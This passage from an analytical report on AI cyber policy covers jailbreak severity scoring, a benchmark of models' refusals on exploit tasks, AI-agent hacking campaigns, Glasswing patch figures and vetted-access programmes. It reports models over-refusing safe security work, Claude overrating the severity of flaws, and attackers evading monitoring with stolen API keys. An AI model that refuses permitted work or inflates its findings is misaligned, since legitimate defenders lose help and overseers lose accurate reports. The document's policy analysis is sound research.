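Any severity score also leaves out much about the real risk. Organisations have long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10, to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber points out that a CVSS base score does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. Similarly, the same jailbreak is much more dangerous in a model that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

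### Thresholds for whole models

OpenAI's High and Critical levels rate a model's abilities rather than a jailbreak. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. One way to reach Critical is to find and build working zero-day exploits for many hardened, critical systems without human help. The framework sets safeguards for each level.

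A threshold of this kind does not fall every time a competitor releases something stronger, so developers cannot use each release to justify the next. But it can go out of date. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a capability that is advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice. If several open-weight models reached OpenAI's Critical level, another model at that level might add little danger.

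A model can be rated Critical while a jailbreak of it is rated CJS-0, because the jailbreak may unlock only something trivial. A laboratory can use a threshold to decide how strong its safeguards need to be, but it needs a separate test to rate a weakness in them.

### CyberDualEval

Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested whether models refuse requests according to how much the answer would help an attacker. Their 430 tasks, each built around a known vulnerability or a security competition challenge, have three phases:

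1. In security analysis, the model gets the code without a description of the flaw and has to find and explain one. The researchers count this as safe.
2. In the proof-of-concept phase, the model gets the description as well and has to demonstrate the flaw. This may be safe or risky.
3. In exploit generation, the model has to achieve an attacker's goal, such as running its own commands on the target or taking private data. The researchers count this as risky.

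Each phase starts afresh, so a refusal in one doesn't affect the next. Three security experts rated the proofs of concept by how much work an attacker would still have to do after receiving a correct answer. At level 1 the answer only triggers the flaw, for instance by crashing the program. At level 2 it gives the attacker limited control, and at level 3 it gives them a powerful, reusable technique. At level 4 it does the damage itself or needs only a trivial change, such as a different file name. The researchers treated levels 1 and 2 as safe, which made 587 of the 1,290 requests safe and 703 risky.

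They checked these levels by giving two open-weight models a flaw to exploit, with and without a working proof of concept. Neither model did much better with a level 1 or 2 proof. With a level 4 proof, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded at 26 of 27 tasks, up from 15 without a proof, and MiMo V2.6 Pro succeeded at 26, up from 21. This measures uplift directly, but from a document rather than a model. The experts assigned the same level only 52.5% of the time, but they agreed on whether a proof was safe or risky 82.4% of the time.

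The researchers then ran ten models through every phase.

| Models | Refused safe proofs of concept | Refused risky proofs of concept | Completed risky tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 100% | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 75.8% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 12.8% | 41.4% |
| Three open-weight models | Almost none | Almost none | 59.3% to 63.6% |

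The last column covers only the risky tasks whose answers the researchers could check automatically, so it isn't based on a random sample of risky tasks.

None of the closed models distinguished well between safe and risky proofs of concept, and Opus 4.8 refused the safe ones more often. The five strictest models differed mainly in how often they refused analysis requests. GPT-6 Astra refused only five of the 430, while Opus 5.5 refused nearly half. Opus 5.5 also became less helpful when users explained themselves. On a smaller set of 50 tasks, it answered 53.4% of the safe requests when the user gave no introduction, but only 37.0% when the user claimed to be doing university coursework.

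Providers' filters or a switch to a weaker model accounted for 99.5% of the closed models' refusals, rather than the model itself declining. Laboratories could therefore fix many of these mistakes by adjusting a classifier, without retraining the model. Some filters also acted late, and in 12 cases Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Terra had already left a working proof or exploit in the user's files before the refusal.

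Saebo and colleagues ran each model only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. More importantly, their levels measure how close an answer brings someone to an attack but don't account for whether that person could have got the answer elsewhere. Many of the flaws have public exploits, so a level 4 answer could have a capability gain of zero on Anthropic's scale. The open-weight results also suggest this, because an attacker refused by Opus 5.5 could have taken many of these tasks to a model that anyone can download.

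### How long a limit is worth keeping

AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If that is right, and the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, open-weight models can complete tasks roughly 36% to 55% as long as closed models can. The gap is large at any one time, but open-weight models catch up quickly on any particular skill.

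Suppose a closed model is the first to acquire some skill, in January. An open-weight model would acquire it between May and August, and from then on a limit on the closed model would stop far fewer attackers. If the laboratory tested the closed model for two months and released it in March, the limit would be fully effective for only two to five months.

Defenders can use those months to repair their systems, but they may need longer. Organisations take more than five months on average to fix a vulnerability, according to research by the security company Veracode, cited by Raconteur. An organisation that learned of a flaw in January might still be exposed in June, when an open-weight model could already find the flaw. If the limit also kept defenders from using the model until March, they would have even less time.

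The lag is an estimate of a general trend, and a particular skill may take longer to spread. mtslive's *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* describes a dispute over a Wall Street Journal headline saying that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity, a claim the analyst Zvi Mowshowitz flatly denied. Open-weight models can also match closed ones on short tasks while remaining well behind on long attacks. Running the largest open-weight models also requires powerful computers, which an attacker must own or rent from a company that might notice.

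A laboratory can allow for this by testing open-weight models on the same tasks that led it to impose a limit. If those models complete the tasks about as cheaply and reliably as its own model, the limit no longer does much to stop attackers but still hinders defenders as much as before. For penetration testing or exploit development, that is a strong reason to loosen the limit. A laboratory can keep a limit on writing ransomware even after the uplift has fallen to nearly zero, because defenders lose almost nothing when a model refuses to write it.

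## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

A model that helps attackers a great deal could still make software safer if it helps defenders even more. Many security researchers expect that result if laboratories make their strongest models widely available. Anthropic doubted this in April 2026 and used Project Glasswing to give a small group of defenders a head start.

### The case for wide access

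Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models makes us*, gives a short statement of the case for wide access. It depends on four premises:

1. Defenders adopt the new tools at least as fast as attackers do.
2. Defenders fix the flaws they find before attackers exploit them.
3. Attackers already have models that are good enough for their purposes, so restricting the best models mostly holds back defenders.
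4. Attackers who use a closed model expose themselves, because its maker can watch what they do and cut them off.

Saxe thinks defenders start with an advantage because they outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software, which they can check before release. He also thinks they have more to gain, because a skilled, well-funded team of attackers can already break into any organisation it chooses.

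Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that even skilled attackers are short of time. Tailored attacks take expert labour, so criminals have kept them for valuable targets. An attack is worth trying if the average gain per attempt is greater than the cost. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of gaining $50,000, which averages out to $500. The attacker loses money if an attempt takes $5,000 of an expert's time, but profits if an AI agent can make it for $50, even though 99 attempts in 100 fail. At that price, it becomes worth attacking organisations that were never worth a criminal's time before.

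Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need AI agents that can attack, to learn how real attacks will unfold. They don't expect safeguards to stop criminals, who can strip them from an open-weight model. But they would confine the attacking agents to audited cyber ranges and use the results to build agents that only defend. Their paper therefore supports giving these abilities to defenders, but not to everyone.

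Saxe would go further and have American laboratories release stronger open-weight models. He accepts that attackers could use these models without being observed, but he is more worried that much of the democratic world's computing will come to depend on models under the Chinese government's indirect control. That worry could justify releasing a model even if the release helped attackers more than defenders, so it is a separate argument from the four premises.

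### The case for a head start

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) argues that many companies will soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. If one were released without them, almost anyone could exploit flawed software cheaply. Anthropic therefore wanted the makers of the most important software to repair it first. A few defenders can do a lot of good this way, since one browser fix protects everyone who installs it.

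Repairing flaws matters even more when chosen defenders get a head start than when access is wide. If those defenders find thousands of flaws but fix few of them before similar models spread, the head start will have achieved little beyond identifying the flaws.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

In Glasswing's first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's update doesn't give the total number that were confirmed or patched, so the count is weak evidence of how much safer the software became. Two partners have published more useful accounts.

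Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 security flaws the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It fixed 423 security flaws from all sources in its April 2026 releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer: "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively."

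Mozilla's 271 fixes are much better evidence that access helps defenders than a count of flaws found would be. They don't amount to 271 prevented attacks, because an attacker usually needs several flaws to take over Firefox, and Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to see which flaws are usable. The fixes also don't show how much Mythos Preview added by itself. Over 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla had already built a system around earlier, publicly available models to test suspected flaws and discard mistakes. Mozilla credits both the better models and its own better methods.

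Cloudflare found about 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that the company dealt with every vulnerability that needed action. It also warns against trying to beat attackers by patching faster. Some security teams now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's publication, but checking that a patch doesn't break anything can take a day. When Cloudflare let the model write its own patches, a few fixed the original bug but quietly broke something else.

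Mozilla and Cloudflare have large engineering teams and control their own code, but open-source maintainers often lack both time and money. Separately from its partners' work, Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes the results on a dashboard. The table compares figures for May and November. The May figures come from Anthropic's update and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). The comparison is rough because the November figures include flaws found by other Claude models.

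| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But Anthropic sent between six and seven new reports for every new patch, so the number of reported flaws without a patch almost tripled. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to slow down. Anthropic says it may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, so the true number of patched flaws may be somewhat higher. However, Anthropic counts a patch as soon as maintainers release it, even if nobody has installed it.

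Most of the possible flaws have not yet been checked. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and found 94% of them valid, though Anthropic counts a flaw as valid even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without the outside check, so some of those may be mistaken.

Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that about five months into the project, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws but Anthropic's ledger of individual findings showed only 202. Anthropic rarely updated the ledger, which may explain part of the gap. Claude also seems to exaggerate severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability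 data, but anyone can check his counts against the public ledger. If the partners' total of 10,000 also relied on Claude's ratings, it probably includes many less serious flaws.

Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since attackers could use them to exploit unpatched flaws. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, which lets outsiders check later that nobody has altered the record but can't show whether the flaw was serious.

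Defenders fix the flaws they find at Mozilla and Cloudflare, but not yet in much open-source software. This weakens the case for giving open-source defenders a head start, because finding flaws was not their main difficulty. It doesn't clearly support wide access either, because more people with the model would send the same maintainers more reports.

Wide access helps organisations that can repair their own code. Anthropic says that companies used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It says they were this fast because they were fixing their own software and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Better models may also make reports easier to check. Cloudflare found that Mythos Preview's reports took less effort to judge because many came with a working proof of concept.

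### Who adopts the tools faster

No one seems to have published a comparison of how quickly defenders and attackers adopt AI. Saxe points out that models able to write convincing scam messages had been available for years without transforming crime. In July he wrote that the sudden crisis supporters of restriction seemed to predict had not happened.

That evidence is now dated. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the security company CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October before the month ended. CrowdStrike may have become better at recognising such attacks, so the true increase could be smaller.

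Many of the October attacks that researchers described used ARTEX, free software that gives a model hacking tools and splits an intrusion into tasks for several agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that Google's researchers had seen several groups using it since late August. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but copies still circulate.

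Attackers can download a working system and point it at a new target. Defenders can share some of their tools too, but Mozilla says that much of its system has to fit a project's particular software and how that project's engineers handle bugs. Saxe is right that there are more defenders than attackers, but most defenders have to adapt their tools separately, and a fast defender doesn't protect a slow one unless they use the same software.

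### What attackers can do with the models they have

The best-documented large campaign began on 17 October. The hackers, whom CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China, used ARTEX mainly with the Chinese model DeepSeek. CrowdStrike's report, as quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, describes attacks on more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, semiconductor companies and telecommunications providers.

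CrowdStrike told the news site CyberScoop that about 140 of the targets were compromised, but it had only moderate confidence in some of those cases. In its report, the company confirmed that the hackers went on to work inside nine networks. Nine is the safer figure for proven harm, although the true number is probably higher.

Attackers used a model in these incidents, but that doesn't mean that the model caused them. Vapor Panda had been targeting governments and companies since 2021 and might have entered some of these networks anyway. AI probably added speed and scale. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, said that a human hacker typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Many of those commands may have achieved nothing. But by working on so many targets at once, the group had overcome some of the shortage of labour that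 Zhuo and colleagues describe, although a human operator was still giving the agents instructions.

IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) describes an earlier campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker, probably working alone, used DeepSeek against 460 targets. The attacker obtained login cookies from three systems, a success rate below 1%. Vapor Panda's rate was over 4%, counting only its nine confirmed cases. The two campaigns had different targets and may have used different versions of DeepSeek, but the comparison suggests that the operators' skill and the software around the model matter a great deal.

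It is unclear from the evidence whether American safeguards pushed this attacker towards DeepSeek, although the news site Forkast says they did. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks that uncovered the campaign, found that the attacker's records for Claude Code contained only connection tests, checks of which model was running and one installation request. They don't show Claude refusing to attack anything. The attacker might have expected a refusal, or might have preferred DeepSeek for its price.

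Both campaigns support Saxe's claim that attackers already have adequate models, at least for attacking many organisations through known weaknesses. But neither campaign shows that DeepSeek can combine several minor bugs into a serious exploit, as Mythos Preview did for Cloudflare. Restricting access to models with that skill could still prevent attacks on well-maintained systems until open-weight models acquire it.

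Chinese laboratories may also slow the spread of such skills. The reporters Ding and Anderson wrote in November that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive abilities of new models, and that Alibaba had released its latest Qwen model without publishing its weights. China's commerce ministry had proposed an export ban on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Saxe had argued that trying to stop the spread "just clearly won't work", partly because the United States and China would not cooperate. China now has its own reasons for restraint, although nobody can take back the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

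### What monitoring catches

Saxe expects attackers to avoid relying heavily on closed models because laboratories watch for abuse, but many still use them. *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 67.3% of the 832 accounts Anthropic banned and then studied had used Claude for preparation such as writing malware. Only 6.5% had used it for the harder task of moving through a network after breaking in.

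The proportion of these users whom Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Anthropic believes AI made them more dangerous. The proportion may also have risen because the company got better at catching serious attackers, and it studied only accounts for which it had enough information.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 that show the value and limits of monitoring. One Chinese-speaking group had Claude search for flaws in security products around the clock, and one of its automated searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and shared information about its cases with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate, neither of which would have been possible with an open-weight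 model.

Monitoring is less effective when attackers steal access. Anthropic's customers connect their software to the model with API keys, secret codes that also link usage to the account being charged. To Anthropic, a thief using a stolen key looks like the customer who owns it. Criminals used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, and a political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In one intrusion, that hacker took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Even when monitoring exposes an attacker, it can be too late to protect the victims.

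Anthropic found no cyber misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in this period and partly credits their safeguards. The result is encouraging but early, since Fable 5 had been on general sale for only about two months by the end of August.

### Browsers and infusion pumps

The balance between attack and defence also depends on how long fixes take to reach users. One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, encryption software used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to set up a fake banking website that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched it, but every product that contains wolfSSL also needs the update.

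Suppose a similar flaw affects a browser that updates itself and a hospital's infusion pump. The delays below are invented.

| Delay | Browser | Infusion pump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maintainers write the patch | 14 days | 14 days |
| Manufacturer adds and tests it | 7 days | 90 days |
| Owner installs it | 7 days | Up to 365 days |
| Total | 28 days | Up to 469 days |

If defenders get a model 120 days before attackers do, the browser is safe about three months before attackers get it, but the pump may stay vulnerable for almost a year afterwards.

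The pump may be in danger much sooner, because once the maintainers publish their patch on day 14, attackers can study it to find the flaw. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview can turn known flaws whose patches are not yet widely installed into working exploits, and CrowdStrike (2026) reports that China-linked hackers have exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of a public proof of concept. The patch that protects browser users could therefore expose the hospital for up to 455 days. Keeping quiet about the flaw would not be safe either, because somebody else may find it.

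For software like the browser, the researchers have the better argument once attackers have comparable models. The browser's makers can find a flaw, fix it and deliver the fix within weeks, so withholding the model from them wastes time. Giving defenders a head start makes more sense before attackers have such models, for software that a few people maintain and many depend on. Those maintainers need money and staff for repairs as well as a model. Anthropic has said it will steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

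Neither approach protects the pump much if the hospital relies on patches. Keeping the pump off the internet and separating it from the computers where staff open email protects the hospital better, because an intruder who knows about the flaw then can't reach it. Cloudflare similarly recommends making flaws harder to reach and limiting what an attacker gains from one. Saxe wants defenders to use AI on ordinary weaknesses such as exposed administration pages, missing login checks and networks with no internal barriers. A hospital could use a public model for much of that work, if the model's safeguards don't block it.

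## Deciding who counts as a trusted defender

If a public model refuses to help a hospital's security team, the team can apply for trusted access, under which a laboratory relaxes some safeguards for users it has vetted. To decide whom to trust, the laboratory can consider an applicant's identity, employer, stated plans and home country.

Verifying identity usually means matching a passport or similar document to a face. A match doesn't prove that somebody is honest, but it helps a laboratory keep out people it has already banned, and an attacker who has shown a real passport is easier to prosecute. An employer can supervise and dismiss its staff, and it has money and a reputation to lose, but some good security researchers have no employer.

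A user's stated purpose is weak evidence by itself, since attackers also claim to be defenders. It becomes more useful once the laboratory can compare it with what the user does. If someone gets access to analyse malware and then starts scanning a stranger's network, the laboratory can act without proving bad intent.

Nationality is a proxy for the risk that a foreign government will recruit or compel someone. It is a poor guide to the risk any one person poses, and people easily confuse it with location. The writer okhodjaev distinguishes the US government's negotiations over who gets a new model from the laboratories' own country rules. OpenAI, for instance, publishes a list of supported countries and warns that people who use its service from elsewhere may lose their accounts. A French citizen living in Boston would satisfy that rule but not one that excluded foreigners.

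### From Glasswing to an application form

Anthropic first chose the defenders itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reported the launch of Project Glasswing on 7 April. Anthropic judged applicants by which organisation they belonged to and how much other people depended on that organisation's software. According to Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent the next two months lobbying for a place, and by early June more than 200 companies and governments had access.

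Anthropic also had a more open scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, which at first covered only its Opus and Sonnet models. Since October it has had three tiers, all of which include the stronger Mythos models. The table gives the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December 2026.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking suspected flaws | Penetration tests, simulated attacks, exploit development | Tests of systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques |
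| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An application goes through five steps:

1. The applicant registers as an individual or an organisation. An individual shows a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one administrator applies for everybody.
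2. The applicant describes their security work and sends any evidence the tier requires.
3. An organisation attests that it has certain security controls. For Red Team Access these include background checks, devices that the organisation controls and limits on outgoing network traffic.
4. Anthropic decides. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. Applicants who qualify only for a lower tier get that tier while the review continues.
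5. On most business accounts, an administrator then switches on access for particular users. If an organisation exceeds its limit in Anthropic's developer console, all its users there lose access until it is back within the limit.

An honest description of the work may be nearly enough for Defense Access, but Red Team Access requires much more. A company's own testing team must prove that the company runs a serious security programme, for example with a recognised certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A testing firm needs an accreditation or similar proof, such as recent credit for finding a flaw in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without any of these must have been in business for a year, employ two certified testers and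 show evidence of recent work.

Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the model for clients needs separate approval for each service or product, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model themselves. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working) and physical damage remain prohibited in every tier.

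Anthropic said in October that it would move Glasswing members into Specialized Access without making them reapply for its current models. Access changed more for volunteer programmers, who had no obvious way to use a Mythos model in April but could apply by December with a paid subscription and a passport.

### What Daybreak Blue no longer unlocks

In June, approved users in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber scheme got fewer refusals from GPT-5.5, and a smaller group could use the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, OpenAI reorganised the scheme into Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

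Individuals prove their identity through the verification company Persona. Biometric Update reports that OpenAI also considers other signs of trustworthiness, such as the health of the applicant's device. Since 1 September individuals have had to sign in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that protects an account even if someone tricks its owner into revealing a password. Those without one go back to the safeguards that apply to the public.

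Companies apply through an administrator, and governments have their own form. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says a few have Red as an exception. Under OpenAI's rules from the end of November, the access each tier gives depends on the model.

| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
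| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Public safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Public safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* quotes Alex Goller of the security company Illumio as saying that Blue fixed the gap that had left Hugging Face's responders without a leading model. Blue covered OpenAI's best general model when it began, but it now offers no extra benefit to individuals using GPT-6 Astra or anything newer, so the gap has partly reopened for those models.

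Anthropic offers its strongest models in every access tier but limits the tasks each tier can use them for, while OpenAI also increasingly limits which models each tier can use. Anthropic's approach is probably better for a responder who only needs malware explained, as long as the classifier can tell that task from a more dangerous one. If the classifier can't make that distinction, OpenAI's approach is safer.

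In both schemes, approved users face fewer blocks but still face some. OpenAI also leaves Daybreak off by default, so approved users have to turn it on for work that needs it.

### Monitoring and losing access

Anthropic requires users in its programme to let it retain data about their use, so it can check for misuse. This is awkward for a hospital, whose logs may contain patients' details and staff passwords. Some organisations have a zero data retention arrangement, which means the laboratory does not store their requests. Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an application form from April, said these organisations were not eligible. Now, an organisation that already has a retention exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without data retention.

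On Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, only organisations exempt from Anthropic's human review of flagged activity can join, because Bedrock does not yet support that review. Anthropic therefore admits only the customers it can observe least. It presumably examined them carefully before exempting them, but a thief who took over one of their accounts would have the same privacy. Anthropic is working on an alternative that would let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control.

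OpenAI handles data retention separately from Daybreak approval. A customer with zero data retention that wants GPT-6 Cyber must first set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. It can also remove a firm that serves customers without permission. People it rejects can reapply after seven days.

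OpenAI was stricter in August, when it said that applicants could not retry or appeal a failed verification and that its support staff could neither overrule nor explain the result. On the same page, it admitted that it had made a technical error in verification and had removed Blue access from the people affected. It apologised and asked some of them to apply again, without promising to restore their access. A researcher could therefore lose access in the middle of an investigation because of OpenAI's mistake.

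### A researcher without an employer

AppSec Santa (2026) describes how Claude blocked an independent researcher's work one spring morning and Anthropic approved the researcher's application that afternoon. The researcher only had to prove their identity to change the result, and did not need an employer to vouch for them.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a payment app and the company doubts that anyone could exploit it. The researcher might have to build an exploit to convince the company. That is Red Team work, which Anthropic offers only to organisations. Under Daybreak, the researcher could use Blue with GPT-6 Sol but not the specialised cyber models.

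A researcher might get around this at Anthropic by registering a company. A testing firm can qualify for access with a recent CVE credit in its own name, and the published list doesn't require it to have more than one employee. Registering a company would add little safety, since the researcher would be running a background check on themselves.

An independent researcher's record is a better basis for trust. Someone who has privately reported twenty flaws and waited for the patches has repeatedly had a chance to misuse what they knew. A laboratory can confirm much of this record with the affected companies. Anthropic accepts public bug bounty profiles as evidence, though a good record doesn't give an individual access to the higher tiers.

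### A volunteer maintainer

Volunteers who maintain widely used software should be among the easiest people to vet, because their project's public history usually shows who approves changes, often over many years. A patient attacker could earn such a role by doing useful work, but that takes far longer than making up a job title. A laboratory could also limit what it allows these volunteers to do by relaxing its safeguards only for work on their own project.

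Both schemes let volunteers apply as individuals. Identity checks will put off some who work under a pseudonym, perhaps because they live under a hostile government. Others may find the cost a greater obstacle than proving they can be trusted, since Anthropic's programme excludes free accounts and people on the cheapest paid plan have to buy credits to use Mythos.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. The credits go to organisations that help maintainers, starting with a small number of larger grants, so a volunteer may have to wait for one of those organisations to choose their project. The backlog of unpatched reports also suggests that many volunteers need time to fix bugs more than they need access to a model.

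### A foreign employee of an American hospital

Suppose a hospital in Ohio employs an Indian citizen to monitor its network. Under Anthropic's ordinary rules, the hospital applies for Defense Access and decides which of its staff may use it. The published requirements do not mention employees' nationality. Under the June directive, Anthropic would have needed a licence to let this person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, but not to let an American colleague use them.

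The government's concern has some basis, since a foreign state can threaten an employee's relatives who still live there. But the hospital has already given this person access to its network, and they could do more damage with that access than with a model that explains malware. The hospital can supervise them, and American courts can punish them, just as they could an American. For Defense Access, knowing someone's nationality adds very little to knowing their identity and employer. It might matter more for Specialized Access, where the work could interest a foreign military.

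The Commerce Department seems to have accepted part of this argument. When it let trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, it also lifted the licence requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Baker McKenzie still advises multinational companies to plan for a model becoming unavailable.

### An allied government's response team

A national response team has a strong claim to trust, because its job is to help victims and a foreign government is accountable for the team's conduct. But such teams often work closely with intelligence agencies and the military.

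An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* said the company was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might use the model for something else. It also considered whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access. Britain's NCSC would be hard to place under these rules, because it does the work Defense Access is for but is part of an intelligence agency.

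OpenAI has dealt with a similar case by limiting what access can be used for. On 23 September it offered Ukraine's government access to Daybreak for defending civilian infrastructure, and it is working through the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Ukraine clearly needs the help, since its response team handled nearly 6,000 incidents in 2025. The civilian limit will be hard to apply because the same power grid supplies homes and army bases.

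An approved team in an allied country may still lose access. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity* that government users in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 in June without warning or contractual remedy. Anthropic could not have promised them continued access, because its own government ordered the cutoff.

### Companies that choose who may defend themselves

Axios calls the two laboratories "kingmakers" because they now help decide which security firms get the best tools. The laboratories also earn money from the customers they approve. OpenAI says that buying its services does not guarantee access to Daybreak, which addresses the concern that access is simply for sale. But it also considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". A large security company can show that easily, while the only technician at a small clinic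 can't, even if the clinic needs the help more.

The laboratories can reply that somebody has to set the conditions and that they see misuse first. They can also point out that access has widened quickly since April. These are good arguments for having conditions, but weaker arguments for vague conditions or unexplained refusals.

Letting officials choose might not satisfy the critics either. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that in June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the administration. According to ABP Live's *OpenAI's Newest GPT 5.6 Model Is Off Limits For Non-US Users*, the preview was open only to users in the United States. OpenAI complied but said the process should not become the long-term default, partly because it kept the best tools from defenders. OpenAI was also protecting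 its sales, though its objection about defenders could apply to its own refusals too.

The evidence Anthropic asks for also favours established firms. An excellent testing company founded last month may have to wait a year unless it has one of the accepted credentials, while an older competitor can apply at once. The delay is there because criminals can register a company in a day. Anthropic could reduce the disadvantage by giving new firms temporary access limited to work on a few named systems whose owners confirm the work. Both laboratories let approved firms use restricted models to serve clients, but this doesn't help the small security firms that compete with those approved firms.

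### Stolen accounts and unauthorised users

Vetting doesn't help if somebody else uses the account. Defense Access users must now replace their API keys at least every seven days. Under this rule, the criminals who used one stolen Claude key for three weeks would have lost access within a week, unless they could steal the new key too. From 15 December, users may no longer use long-lived keys and will need a login method that a fake website can't capture.

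These measures work against outsiders but do much less to stop an approved user from sharing results with a friend or selling them. Limiting the number of users helps a little, since 75 people are easier to watch than 7,000, and monitoring may reveal work that doesn't fit the stated purpose. Some of the other protections also depend on trust. Anthropic can check whether a customer's API keys expire, but it relies on the customer's word that it has done background checks.

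The reports of unauthorised Chinese access to Mythos before the June suspension raise the problem of choosing the wrong customer, which a hardware key can't prevent. In the best-known case, Anthropic had given access to the South Korean company that officials distrusted, and the company denied having ties to China. The US government's part in reviewing Specialized Access is a reasonable response, because intelligence agencies may know things about a company that a laboratory can't find out, but it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the agencies are right about a particular company.

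### Sorting models, outputs or countries

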